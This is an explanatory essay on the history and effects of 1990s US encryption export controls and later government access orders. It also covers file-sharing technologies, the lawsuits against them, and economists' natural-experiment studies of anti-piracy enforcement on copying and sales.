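Most people used only the encryption that came with their browser, email program or operating system, and in the 1990s most of these products came from American companies. The United States accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the Commerce Department and the NSA reported in January 1996 that they could find no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. Foreign encryption came mostly as separate programs, which people had to find, install and remember to use. For these reasons the National Research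 Council concluded that the controls had done a fair amount to slow the use of encryption worldwide, even though hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download a strong program from the internet.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. Netscape offered a 40-bit browser for download and a 128-bit version in a box, and far more Americans used the download because it was much more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, but the committee expected that many would not. American firms made about half their sales abroad, so selling two versions of a product meant extra marketing and support costs, with each version serving only half the market. Many companies made one weak version instead. Bernstein's *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog, reports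 that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA. RSA, a method by which two computers agree on a key, was weak at that length. Its keys need to be longer than the 40-bit and 128-bit keys above because an attacker can break them by splitting a large number into its factors, which is much quicker than trying every key.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the rules caused. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, and suspected that indifference to security was as much to blame as export law. Low use in the United States doesn't settle the question, because the export rules had weakened products there too. Evidence from after the repeal is more informative. According to the cr.yp.to blog, connections to Facebook still weren't encrypted in 2010, when it had half a billion users and no export rule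 prevented encryption. The controls plausibly account for several years of weak keys in software that had encryption, but for much less of the time that people spent with no encryption at all.

Some of the damage from the export rules came later. To sell abroad, software makers had built weak "export-grade" modes into their web browsers and servers, and many servers still supported those modes fifteen years after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited them. In FREAK, an attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which faulty browsers accepted even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key and read the traffic. Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on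 keys. It needed no faulty browser because the flaw was in the protocol itself. Many servers also used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it against all of them. Vermeer adds that as late as 2023, researchers traced vulnerabilities in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use, partly to the practice of allowing export-grade encryption.

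### Why the government gave up

In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as supporting terrorism. The rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

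The ease of copying software cannot fully explain why the controls ended. PGP was circulating abroad in 1991, yet the government kept the controls for more than eight years after that. It agreed to the 40-bit limit in 1992, when anyone with a modem could already get stronger encryption. These decisions make sense if officials cared mostly about the millions of people who would never bother to download PGP, because controlling Netscape's and Microsoft's products was still useful after the government had lost control of PGP.

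That control cost American firms more as business moved online. Hoffman and colleagues repeat the example of Brokat, a German company that barely existed in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and within a few years it held half the European market. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so American firms stood to lose much more than encryption sales. They lobbied hard, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have lifted most of the controls. The researchers' findings were presented to Congress on 10 June of that year, three months before the administration's announcement, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* claims that the survey arguably led to the change. But the university is describing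 its own project, and the appeal ruling for Bernstein had come only a month before the findings were presented, so the timing can't separate the survey's effect from the ruling's.

Online commerce was able to grow without widespread strong encryption. Bernstein points out that Amazon's revenue grew from under $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force and most web encryption was weak. Commerce seems to have mattered mainly because it created large companies with a reason to fight the controls.

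The lawsuits threatened to take the decision away from the government, but no court had made a final ruling to that effect when the rules changed, and the ruling for Junger came three months later. Vermeer instead emphasises the loss of agreement between officials and the private sector. In the late 1970s, the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, then reached a compromise with academics on security reviews of their work. Nobody kept up a similar effort with industry in the 1990s.

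Easy copying probably contributed to the controls' failure indirectly, by keeping their benefit small. The foreign targets that intelligence agencies most wanted to monitor could get strong encryption anyway, and major powers wrote their own. Once the controls were also costing American companies business, that benefit was too small to justify them. A government that believed it was keeping encryption from hostile states might have resisted the same lobbying for much longer.

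### Orders to Apple and message scanning

Governments that want to read encrypted data have since turned to the large companies that supply most of the encryption people use. Schneier and colleagues predicted that forcing these companies to build in a means of access would mostly affect people with nothing to hide, because a careful criminal could switch to one of the hundreds of foreign products on their list. But a company like Apple has offices and employees, which give governments a point of control they never had with PGP.

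In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that a tribunal, in order to hear the case, assumed that the notice required Apple to be able to hand over data from its iCloud storage service for users anywhere in the world. Apple responded in February by no longer offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups, photos and notes so that even Apple cannot read them. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can answer a lawful request, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. Apple's iMessage and FaceTime kept their end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys.

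The United States objected to a British order to Apple that covered Americans. Lautier's *Chiffrement Apple* reports that the British government withdrew the order in August 2025 and then issued a second one, reportedly for British users only, which Apple has been contesting since July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the government must admit that it had given Apple a notice, but the ruling did not cancel the demand. British users who had not already turned on Advanced Data Protection still cannot do so. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* says a final hearing is expected in 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers its customers.

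One order took a strong encryption option away from nearly everyone in Britain who had not yet chosen it. Someone with a particular reason to hide a file can still encrypt it with a separate program before uploading it. The 2016 survey found 47 foreign file-encryption products.

The European Union has considered a similar duty for messaging companies. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order a service to search its users' messages for child sexual abuse material. A company doesn't have the key to end-to-end encrypted messages, so in practice it would have to check them on the sender's phone before encryption. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. Two years later the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position but kept a voluntary version, and the two sides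 still had to agree on a final text. Compulsory scanning would have covered users of popular apps, but anyone able to compile an open-source messaging program could have left the scanner out.

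## Historical record: file sharing after the courts closed Napster

Napster, which the college student Shawn Fanning released in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. When a user logged on, the program sent a list of that user's shared songs to the company's servers. Every search went through those servers, which checked the combined list and returned the names of people online who had the song. The two users' computers then connected and transferred the file directly, without sending it through Napster's servers.

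The central index gave record companies a single point where they could try to stop the copying. They sued Napster in December 1999, and in July 2000 a federal judge ordered it to stop helping users copy their recordings. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of that order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster could find infringing titles in its index and lock users out. The University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* explains that the court treated this power as an "ability to supervise" users, although Napster rarely used it. The company tried to filter out copyrighted songs, but users got around the filter by misspelling band names, and the service went offline in July 2001.

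Napster's competitors had prepared for its closure. One of them, StreamCast, ran a Napster-compatible network to capture what an executive called "the flood of their 32 million users" in an email if a court shut Napster down. The Supreme Court later quoted the email in an opinion that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published online.

### Searching without a central index

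One replacement, Gnutella, came out before the ruling. Programmers at Nullsoft, an AOL subsidiary, posted it in March 2000. AOL withdrew it almost at once, but people had already downloaded copies, and other programmers worked out how it communicated and wrote compatible programs.

On Gnutella, each computer lists only its own files. A search goes to the few computers connected to the user's, which check their lists and pass the request to their own neighbours. If each computer forwards the request to four new ones, the request reaches 1,364 computers in five steps. Nobody has to run a central server, but every search takes up capacity on many machines and may still not reach one that has a rare song.

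Kazaa, a Dutch program, reduced this traffic by turning some users' faster computers into "supernodes". Each supernode kept an index of the files on nearby computers and could pass searches to other supernodes. Kazaa still had an index, but it was split among private computers that their owners could switch off at any time.

Film studios and record companies sued StreamCast, whose Morpheus program used Gnutella, and Grokster, which had licensed Kazaa's technology. In 2004 the appeals court that had ruled against Napster ruled for these two companies. Its opinion, *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd* (on Justia), relied largely on the fact that neither company kept an index of files. The copyright owners had told the companies about particular files, but the companies could do nothing to stop anyone from copying them. Even if both companies had closed and switched off all their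 computers, users could have kept sharing files with little or no interruption. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music-piracy case in which a court had shielded file-sharing companies from liability.

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It ruled that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement. StreamCast had courted Napster's users, neither company had tried to filter copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. The justices also reasoned that pursuing distributors was practical because suing every user might be impossible.

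Grokster closed that November. By then people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two companies' programs, and a ruling against the distributors could not undo those downloads. EFF's *RIAA v. The People* reports that when Kazaa and other companies agreed to filter their networks, unfiltered programs soon overtook them. EFF had represented StreamCast in court, so it had a side in the dispute. But its observation that a computer science undergraduate could write a new file-sharing program in a few weeks points to a real difficulty for the industry, because replacements were easy to create as well as to copy.

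### BitTorrent and the Pirate Bay

Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 as an efficient way to distribute large files. It splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads some of them passes those pieces on to others while waiting for the rest. A small "torrent" file contains a digital fingerprint of each piece, so the program can reject damaged or fake ones. The torrent file also contains the address of a tracker, a server that sends participants a list of others sharing the file.

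BitTorrent had no search function, so people looked for torrent files on ordinary websites, which brought back a control point that Gnutella had removed. The best known of these sites, the Pirate Bay in Sweden, also ran a large tracker. Swedish police seized its servers in 2006, but the site was back within days. In April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men connected with the site of assisting copyright infringement. It sentenced each of them to a year in prison and ordered them to pay damages of 30 million kronor, then about $3.6 million. The site held no films or songs, but the court found that its search page, its stored torrent files and its tracker helped users infringe. An appeals court later shortened three of the sentences and increased the damages.

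By the time of the trial, BitTorrent no longer needed trackers. In 2005 programmers had begun adding a distributed hash table, which spreads the tracker's list across users' computers as follows:

- Each torrent has a long identifying number, and each computer picks a number of the same length for itself.
- The computers whose numbers are closest to a torrent's number store the addresses of people sharing it.
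- A newcomer asks any computer it knows for others with closer numbers, then asks those, and continues until it reaches the stored addresses.

Each round at least halves the remaining distance, so even with ten million computers a search should take no more than about two dozen rounds.

Magnet links then removed the need for websites to store torrent files. A magnet link is a line of text containing the torrent's number. The user's program looks up the number in the hash table, finds people who are sharing the file, and gets the torrent file from them. The Pirate Bay shut down its tracker seven months after the verdict and replaced most of its torrent files with magnet links in 2012. That year one user compressed the links for about 1.6 million torrents into a 90-megabyte archive. The index, which the darknet paper had described as the only part that legal action could disable, was now easy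 to copy too.

But few people wanted to search an archive on their own disk, so websites remained useful and the police kept pursuing them. Swedish police raided the Pirate Bay again in December 2014, taking it offline for about seven weeks.

Lawsuits affected which file-sharing designs survived, because users of a closed service moved to whatever still worked. But not every design was a response to the latest court ruling. Gnutella appeared while the Napster case was still under way, and BitTorrent solved a problem of speed and cost.

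### DeCSS and the DVD

Music CDs normally had no encryption, so anyone with a suitable computer could copy songs from them. Film studios, by contrast, encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that broke this encryption.

All protected DVDs used the same system, and manufacturers had already sold millions of players that depended on it. The studios could not switch to a new system without making new discs unplayable on those players. One program that broke the system therefore also worked on films the studios released later.

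The studios sued the publisher of *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS on its website. In August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere. Kaplan thought DeCSS spread more like a contagious disease than like an illness caused by a poisoned well. Closing the well ends the outbreak, but removing the original source does little when a disease passes from person to person. He issued the order anyway, since he did not think the defendants should escape a ban merely because other people were doing the same thing.

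An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. DVD sales kept rising for several years after the leak. Copied films were still slow to download over most home connections, and discs were easy to buy or rent.

### The risk of being sued

On 8 September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group for American record companies, announced lawsuits against 261 people. Its investigators used the same file-sharing programs as the users to search for its members' songs, and recorded the internet addresses of computers offering them. The RIAA then used subpoenas to make internet providers name the customers. At first it did this without suing anyone, but in December 2003 an appeals court ruled that the law did not permit such subpoenas for files on customers' own computers. After that the RIAA had to sue an unnamed person before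 it could ask a court for the name.

This method produced some embarrassing mistakes. The RIAA accused a grandmother with a Macintosh of using a version of Kazaa that ran only on Windows, and it sued a woman who had died months earlier.

The campaign ended in 2008. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Music industry stops suing song swappers* reported that the RIAA had sued about 35,000 people, that most had settled for around $3,500, and that the RIAA had spent more on legal costs than it collected. The 35,000 may include people who received a demand but never faced a lawsuit. The Benton Institute's *Music Industry to Abandon Mass Suits* says the industry had "opened legal proceedings" against that many people, while EFF says it had "targeted" them. The RIAA had confirmed just over 18,000 lawsuits by April 2007.

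In early 2004 the Pew Internet and American Life Project estimated that more than 20 million Americans used file-sharing programs. Dividing 35,000 by 20 million gives a risk of about one in 570 over the five-year campaign. With an average settlement of $3,500, the expected payment was about $6 in total, or $1.20 a year, at a time when Apple's iTunes store charged 99 cents for a song.

Some people stopped sharing and others started, so more than 20 million probably took part at some point, which would make the average risk lower. But the risk varied widely between users, because the RIAA pursued only people who offered files to others. If these people made up a tenth of users, for example, their risk was 1.75% and their expected payment about $61. Someone who turned off sharing could keep downloading with almost no risk. Cases rarely went to trial, but those that did could be ruinous. In 2007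 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge set the verdict aside, but an appeals court restored that sum in 2012.

The threat seemed to work at first. The share of internet users who told Pew that they downloaded music fell from 29% before the campaign to 14% at the end of 2003. But the market research firm NPD found that file sharing rose by 14% between September and November, so some users may have stopped admitting to it without stopping. According to BigChampagne, which monitored the networks, traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

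The RIAA claimed that the lawsuits had kept file sharing in check while legal sales grew. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008), EFF lawyer Fred von Lohmann accepted that the lawsuits had deterred some people but pointed out that file sharing had still grown. Both could be right, because home internet connections became much faster during those years and file sharing might have grown even more without the lawsuits.

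### Music revenue and visits to piracy sites

Worldwide sales of physical recordings were worth $22.3 billion in 1999, according to the World Economic Forum (2023), which used figures from IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body. Total revenue fell to $13.1 billion in 2014. It then rose every year, reaching $31.7 billion in 2025, with 69.6% of that coming from streaming, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

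The recovery is smaller when adjusted for inflation. In 2025 dollars, using American consumer prices, revenue was roughly $43 billion in 1999 and $18 billion in 2014. Even after the recovery, the industry was earning about a quarter less than at its peak. These comparisons are approximate because IFPI recalculates past figures when exchange rates change. WIPO Magazine's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, for example, puts 2014 revenue at $14 billion.

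Figures on visits to piracy sites begin much later. Akamai, an internet services company, reported 132 billion visits in the first nine months of 2021, using data from MUSO, which sells anti-piracy services. That is an annual rate of about 176 billion. MUSO's *What 216 Billion Visits to Piracy Sites Reveal About Global Media* reports 216.3 billion visits in 2024, down 5.7% from the previous year, which implies about 229 billion in 2023. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 185.6 billion in 2025. Only 8.4 billion of those were for music, 40% fewer than in 2024.

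A visit might mean watching one episode or downloading thousands of songs, and the count leaves out paid pirate television services. The European Union's intellectual property office publishes its own trend reports, but *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) lists MUSO as the source of its website data, so the reports are not an independent check.

Revenue figures alone cannot show that file sharing caused the fall in music revenue or that streaming caused the recovery, although the timing fits. Listeners were also buying single songs instead of whole albums, and many had finished replacing their vinyl records with CDs. Streaming grew after a decade of lawsuits, so its effect on revenue cannot be separated from theirs. Piracy can also fall sharply for unrelated reasons. Visits to film piracy sites fell by 31% in 2025, and MUSO thinks this was partly because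 the 2023 Hollywood strikes had left fewer new films to copy. Natural experiments are better suited to separating these causes.

### Enforcement after Cox v. Sony

After the mass lawsuits, the RIAA asked internet providers to warn customers and eventually disconnect those who ignored the warnings. Warnings were much cheaper than lawsuits, and the RIAA said it sent more of them in a few months than in the previous five years. Internet providers were also a control point that file-sharing software could not bypass, because every user needed a connection.

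Sony and other music companies later sued the internet provider Cox Communications for continuing to serve customers it knew were repeat infringers. The companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and won $1 billion from a jury, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court then rejected one of the two grounds for liability and ordered the damages recalculated, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The remaining ground was contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe.

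On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that ground too. It held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Seven justices joined the opinion, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep a broader rule, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports.

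American copyright owners can still sue people who share files and companies that, like StreamCast, promote infringement. But they have lost much of their power to make an ordinary internet provider disconnect customers, because knowing about infringement is no longer enough to make the provider liable.

Other governments act against piracy sites directly. British internet providers have blocked them for years, and MUSO thinks this probably helped the United Kingdom fall from fourth to ninth in visits to television piracy sites. MUSO has a commercial interest in enforcement, and a country's rank also depends on how many visits other countries make. Indonesia shut down 1,004 piracy sites between January 2025 and May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Indonesia shuts down over 1000 sites* (2026). Indonesians still made about 11 billion visits to piracy sites in 2025, the fourth-highest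 total of any country.

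## Natural experiments: what anti-piracy enforcement did to copying and sales

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of one anti-piracy law or website closure from everything else that changed at the time. They measure the change among the people an event affected, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that it did not affect. If sales rise from 100 to 130 in a country with a new law and from 100 to 110 in its neighbour, the estimated effect is 30 − 10, or 20.

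The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a recession or a hit album. It gives the wrong answer if the two countries' trends would have diverged anyway, so researchers check that the countries had similar trends before the event. They also run placebo tests, in which they pretend the event happened in another country or year and see whether the method still finds an effect.

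Copying can fall without sales rising. Someone who downloads a hundred albums for free may buy two, or none, once downloading becomes risky. A large fall in copying may therefore not show up in sales figures, and counts of visits to piracy sites don't measure what record companies gained.

### The dispute over lost sales

Enforcement can restore only the sales that copying took away, and economists have disagreed about whether copying took any. A free copy can replace a purchase, but it can also introduce people to music they later buy. Comparing downloaders with everyone else doesn't show which effect is larger, because keen music fans download more and also buy more.

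In 2007 Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf tried to get around this problem with the German school calendar. According to *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), the pair reasoned that German children on holiday in 2002 spent more time at their computers, which gave American users more files to download and faster downloads. Economists call an outside event like this an instrument, because it changes how much people download but should not otherwise affect what they buy. If file sharing hurt sales, the albums that Americans could download more easily during German holidays should have sold worse in American shops. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf found no such effect.

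Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, rejected the instrument outright, writing in the title of a 2010 paper that it "fails the laugh test". He had earlier compared record sales across American cities, using the share of people with internet access as a stand-in for file sharing, and found that file sharing had reduced sales.

Both approaches have weak points. The German holidays are a useful instrument only if German users supplied enough of the files to make a noticeable difference to Americans. If they didn't, the study would have found no effect even if file sharing was greatly reducing record sales. Internet access is a crude measure of file sharing because it doesn't capture how much people download. Adermon and Liang point out that in Sweden in 2009, internet traffic fell sharply while the number of people with a connection stayed the same. A new internet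 connection also gives people other entertainment, which may reduce record sales even if they don't share files.

Most later studies find, as Liebowitz did, that file sharing reduced music sales, but they differ on how much and for whom. Two studies used the temporary fall in copying after the RIAA announced its lawsuits in 2003. One found that file sharing hurt popular albums and helped obscure ones. The other found that it made only the less popular albums drop off the sales charts sooner. Both relied on downloads from a single file-sharing network, whose users may not have been typical. Results for films are more mixed, and some studies find no harm.

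### Sweden's 2009 law

On 1 April 2009 a Swedish law known as IPRED, after the European directive behind it, made it easier to identify people who shared files. A copyright owner with evidence against an internet address could ask a court to order the internet provider to name the customer. The court would agree only if the customer had uploaded protected files or downloaded a great many of them. But BitTorrent users upload as they download, so the law exposed most file sharers. Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% that day.

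Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, used Norway and Finland as comparison countries. They estimated that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% over the first six months, after which the effects almost disappeared.

Their 2010 version gives slightly different totals but shows how the effect faded. Traffic was 22.5% below its expected level in April to June, 14.3% below in July to September, and about normal by the end of the year. Sales of CDs and other physical recordings were 31%, 23% and 9% above their expected level in the same three periods, though the 9% could easily be chance. Placebo tests, which treated the law as if it had taken effect in Norway or in 2008, found no significant effect on music sales.

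Much internet traffic has nothing to do with piracy, so piracy fell by a larger percentage than traffic did. Adermon and Liang assumed, from German figures, that about half of all traffic was piracy. On that assumption, piracy fell by roughly 37% over the six months, and each 1% fall in piracy raised physical music sales by 0.72%. They concluded that physical sales would have been 72% higher without any piracy, a large extrapolation from one country's reaction to one law.

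The law probably lost its effect because almost no one faced any consequences. By late October 2010, no provider had handed over a customer's name, because every case was under appeal. Three providers had said they would destroy the records that linked addresses to customers. TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing, reports that hundreds of thousands of Swedes took steps to evade the law, while the courts dealt with only a handful of file sharers in the law's first few years. In terms of Becker's model of crime, people had overestimated their chance of being caught and then corrected their estimate. Some of the initial fear may have come from the trial of the Pirate Bay's operators, which took place in the weeks around the law's start.

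Digital music sales, by contrast, were about 83% above their expected level in July to September 2009 and twice the expected level in the last three months of the year, when file sharing seemed to have recovered. Adermon and Liang suggest that frightened users tried legal streaming services such as Spotify and kept using them. If so, a short scare had a lasting effect because a good legal alternative happened to be available. But digital sales started from a low base and were still less than a fifth of physical sales in 2009. Spotify was also a Swedish company and might have grown fastest in Sweden even without the law.

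Streaming also makes the recovery in traffic harder to interpret. A person who gives up piracy for Spotify still generates internet traffic, so some of the traffic that returned in late 2009 may have been lawful streaming.

The law had no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales over the six months. DVD sales rose by an estimated 34% in the last quarter, but the effect on traffic had ended by then, so the law probably did not cause the rise. This suggests that the method can pick up other influences when it compares so few countries over so few quarters.

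### HADOPI and the French file sharers

France tried a system of warnings under a law passed in May 2009, usually called HADOPI after the agency it created. The agency would email people whom rights holders had caught sharing files, and send a registered letter after a second offence. After a third offence within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month.

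Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared weekly sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. Sales rose in all six countries as the store grew, but they rose more in France. From the end of March 2009, French customers bought an average of 491,000 songs a week from the four largest record companies, about 22.5% more than the estimated 401,000 they would have bought without the graduated response law. The estimated increase in album sales was similar.

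The increase began before the law existed. French sales started to rise relative to those in the other countries around March 2009, when French Google searches for "HADOPI" first surged during the parliamentary debate. The agency sent its first warnings only in September 2010 and had punished nobody by the time the data ended, so the 2009 increase came from the publicity rather than from penalties.

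To check whether piracy was involved, Danaher and colleagues compared types of music. Sales rose by an estimated 30% for rap and hip-hop, which French users copied most, by 17% for rock and pop, and by 7% for classical, folk, jazz and Christian music, which they copied least. A general advertising campaign by Apple would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the estimates were so imprecise that the differences between genres could be due to chance.

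TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French iTunes sales had risen faster before March 2009 than in the two years afterwards. That is not a strong objection to a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares France with its neighbours rather than with its own past. The objection would matter if France had already been pulling ahead of its neighbours. Danaher and colleagues tested for this and found no significant gap between France and the other countries before the end of March. However, they had only nine months of earlier data, and only one country in the study had the law.

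The gain was also small relative to the whole market. Only about 20% of French music sales in 2011 were digital, so even if every digital shop's sales had risen by the same percentage as iTunes's, total music sales would have risen by only about 4%. Danaher and colleagues estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year, while press reports put the cost of running HADOPI at about €12 million. The comparison leaves out any gain in film sales or at other shops, and any burden on internet users.

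Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) came to a different conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, which used a polling company's May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users. About 22% illegally used peer-to-peer networks, which HADOPI monitored, and 30% downloaded illegally from websites and newsgroups, which it did not. On average, respondents put an illegal downloader's chance of being caught at 36%.

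If the law deterred people, those who expected to be caught should have shared less. Arnold and colleagues found that the perceived risk of being caught had no significant effect on whether people shared files or how often, once they corrected for reverse causation. Before the correction, an increase of ten percentage points in the perceived risk went with a fall of one point in the likelihood of using a peer-to-peer network. But that relationship could run the other way, since people who share files and get away with it learn that the risk is low. To correct for this, they used as an instrument some respondents' mistaken belief that HADOPI monitored people who swapped files on USB sticks. This belief raised those respondents' estimate of the risk but shouldn't otherwise have affected whether they used a file-sharing network.

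Their theory helps to explain why. Under a system of warnings, the first detection carries no penalty, so a user can share files until a warning arrives and then decide whether to stop. Few people reached the penalty stage. The French Ministry of Culture reported 5.4 million warnings by September 2015 but only 400 cases sent to the courts. The agency knew the outcome of 56 of these, and the fines ranged from €50 to €1,000.

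People could also easily avoid the warnings by moving from the monitored networks to the unmonitored sites. Arnold and colleagues found signs of this shift among people with many friends who pirated, but not in the sample as a whole. Two-thirds of respondents thought that HADOPI monitored at least two kinds of copying that it did not, so people with knowledgeable friends had an advantage.

iTunes sales rose in spring 2009, before the agency began its own campaigns in mid-2010. This timing is evidence against Arnold and colleagues' explanation that the rise came from public education and better information about legal shops. Still, the survey doesn't refute the sales study. It compared people who were all living under the law, three years after the first publicity, so it could not have detected people who were scared off illegal copying in 2009 and never resumed. A nervous minority may have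 moved to iTunes at the start, so that the remaining copiers were harder to frighten. In the agency's own 2011 survey, which Copyright Evidence's *Hadopi (2011)* summarises, almost half of those who admitted to illegal use said the law would not change what they did, and a third said they were willing to change.

### Megaupload

A government can remove a source of files instead of threatening users. On 19 January 2012 the United States closed Megaupload, a storage service where people uploaded films and shared the links. It held 25 petabytes of data, enough to fill about 25,000 one-terabyte drives, and at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. The police gave no warning, so film companies could not have rearranged their release dates around the raid.

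The closure affected every country on the same day, so there was no unaffected country for comparison. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, instead compared countries by how much they had used the site. In December 2011 its visitors amounted to about 17% of internet users in Spain but under 2% in the United States. If the closure led people to buy films legally, sales should have risen most in countries like Spain.

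Across 12 countries, each extra percentage point of Megaupload use went with an increase of 2.5% to 3.3% in digital film purchases after the site closed. Danaher and Smith calculated that digital revenue from sales and rentals was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the following 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern when they repeated the analysis a year later, with no closure.

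The estimated increase varied widely between countries. By the same formula, even the lower estimate implies that digital purchases rose by about half in Spain and by less than 5% in the United States. Spaniards had been buying fewer than 2,400 films a week from the studios in the sample, against 166,000 in the United States, so a big percentage increase in Spain meant few extra sales. Four countries where Megaupload was heavily used (Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico) account for much of the pattern, and anything else that raised their sales that winter would distort the result. Digital services took about 7% of the world's spending on films in 2012, so if nothing else changed, the gain was worth about 0.5% of all film spending.

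Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, found that some films lost cinema revenue after Megaupload closed. They compared the weekend takings of films that had been available on Megaupload with those of films that had not, using 308 films in 14 countries. Compared with films that had a mid-sized release, the tenth that opened on the most screens did much better after the closure, and the tenth that opened on the fewest did much worse.

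They suggest that piracy works as free publicity. Someone who watches a small film on Megaupload may recommend it to a friend, who then pays to see it at the cinema. The biggest releases don't need this publicity because studios advertise them heavily, so they lose less when pirates stop recommending them.

The idea is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was. For the smallest releases, the central estimate was a fall of 85% compared with mid-sized ones, with a plausible range of 4% to 98%. For the widest releases, it was a rise of 273%, with a range of 47% to 843%. The average film available on Megaupload appeared to lose two-thirds of its takings, a result that is hard to believe and was barely statistically significant. Only about one in eighteen of the weekly figures came from after the closure. Small films also stay in cinemas longer, so they make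 up a growing share of the sample as the weeks pass.

The two Megaupload studies can both be right. Danaher and Smith measured purchases and rentals from three major studios, mostly of well-known films that had already left cinemas. Word of mouth matters more while a film is still showing, and it matters more for an independent documentary than for a Harry Potter sequel.

### kino.to and blocked websites

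In June 2011 the authorities closed kino.to, which had 79% of the German market for pirated video streaming. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses records of every web page that 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom visited that year. The researchers could therefore follow individual users after the closure, which is impossible with national sales data.

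After the raid, people who had used kino.to reduced their visits to piracy sites by about 27%, far less than if nobody had found a replacement. Across all Germans in the sample, visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% compared with the other countries. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that anyone switched to cinemas, DVDs or licensed online services. Over the next six months, a rival called movie2k.to and a newcomer called kinoX.to each took about a third of the market, and 17 other sites shared the rest. The next raid would have had to close many sites to have the same reach.

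The publicity backfired with some people. Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on news articles about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mostly from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. People who click on such articles may already be curious about piracy, but the fact that the increase varied with the articles' content makes it more likely that the articles had some effect. In France two years earlier, where newspapers were reporting a threat to users, publicity had apparently sent people to iTunes.

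Megaupload's closure may have done more than the kino.to raid because Megaupload's competitors panicked. Several closed or cut back their services, and Fileserve let people download only files they had uploaded themselves. After the kino.to raid, a new site was ready to take its users. In German surveys, the share of people who thought it legal to watch films through sites that link to pirated copies fell from 24% in 2010 to 12% in 2012. Aguiar and colleagues suspect that more Germans would have switched to lawful services if these had been cheaper and had offered more films, citing work by Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, among others.

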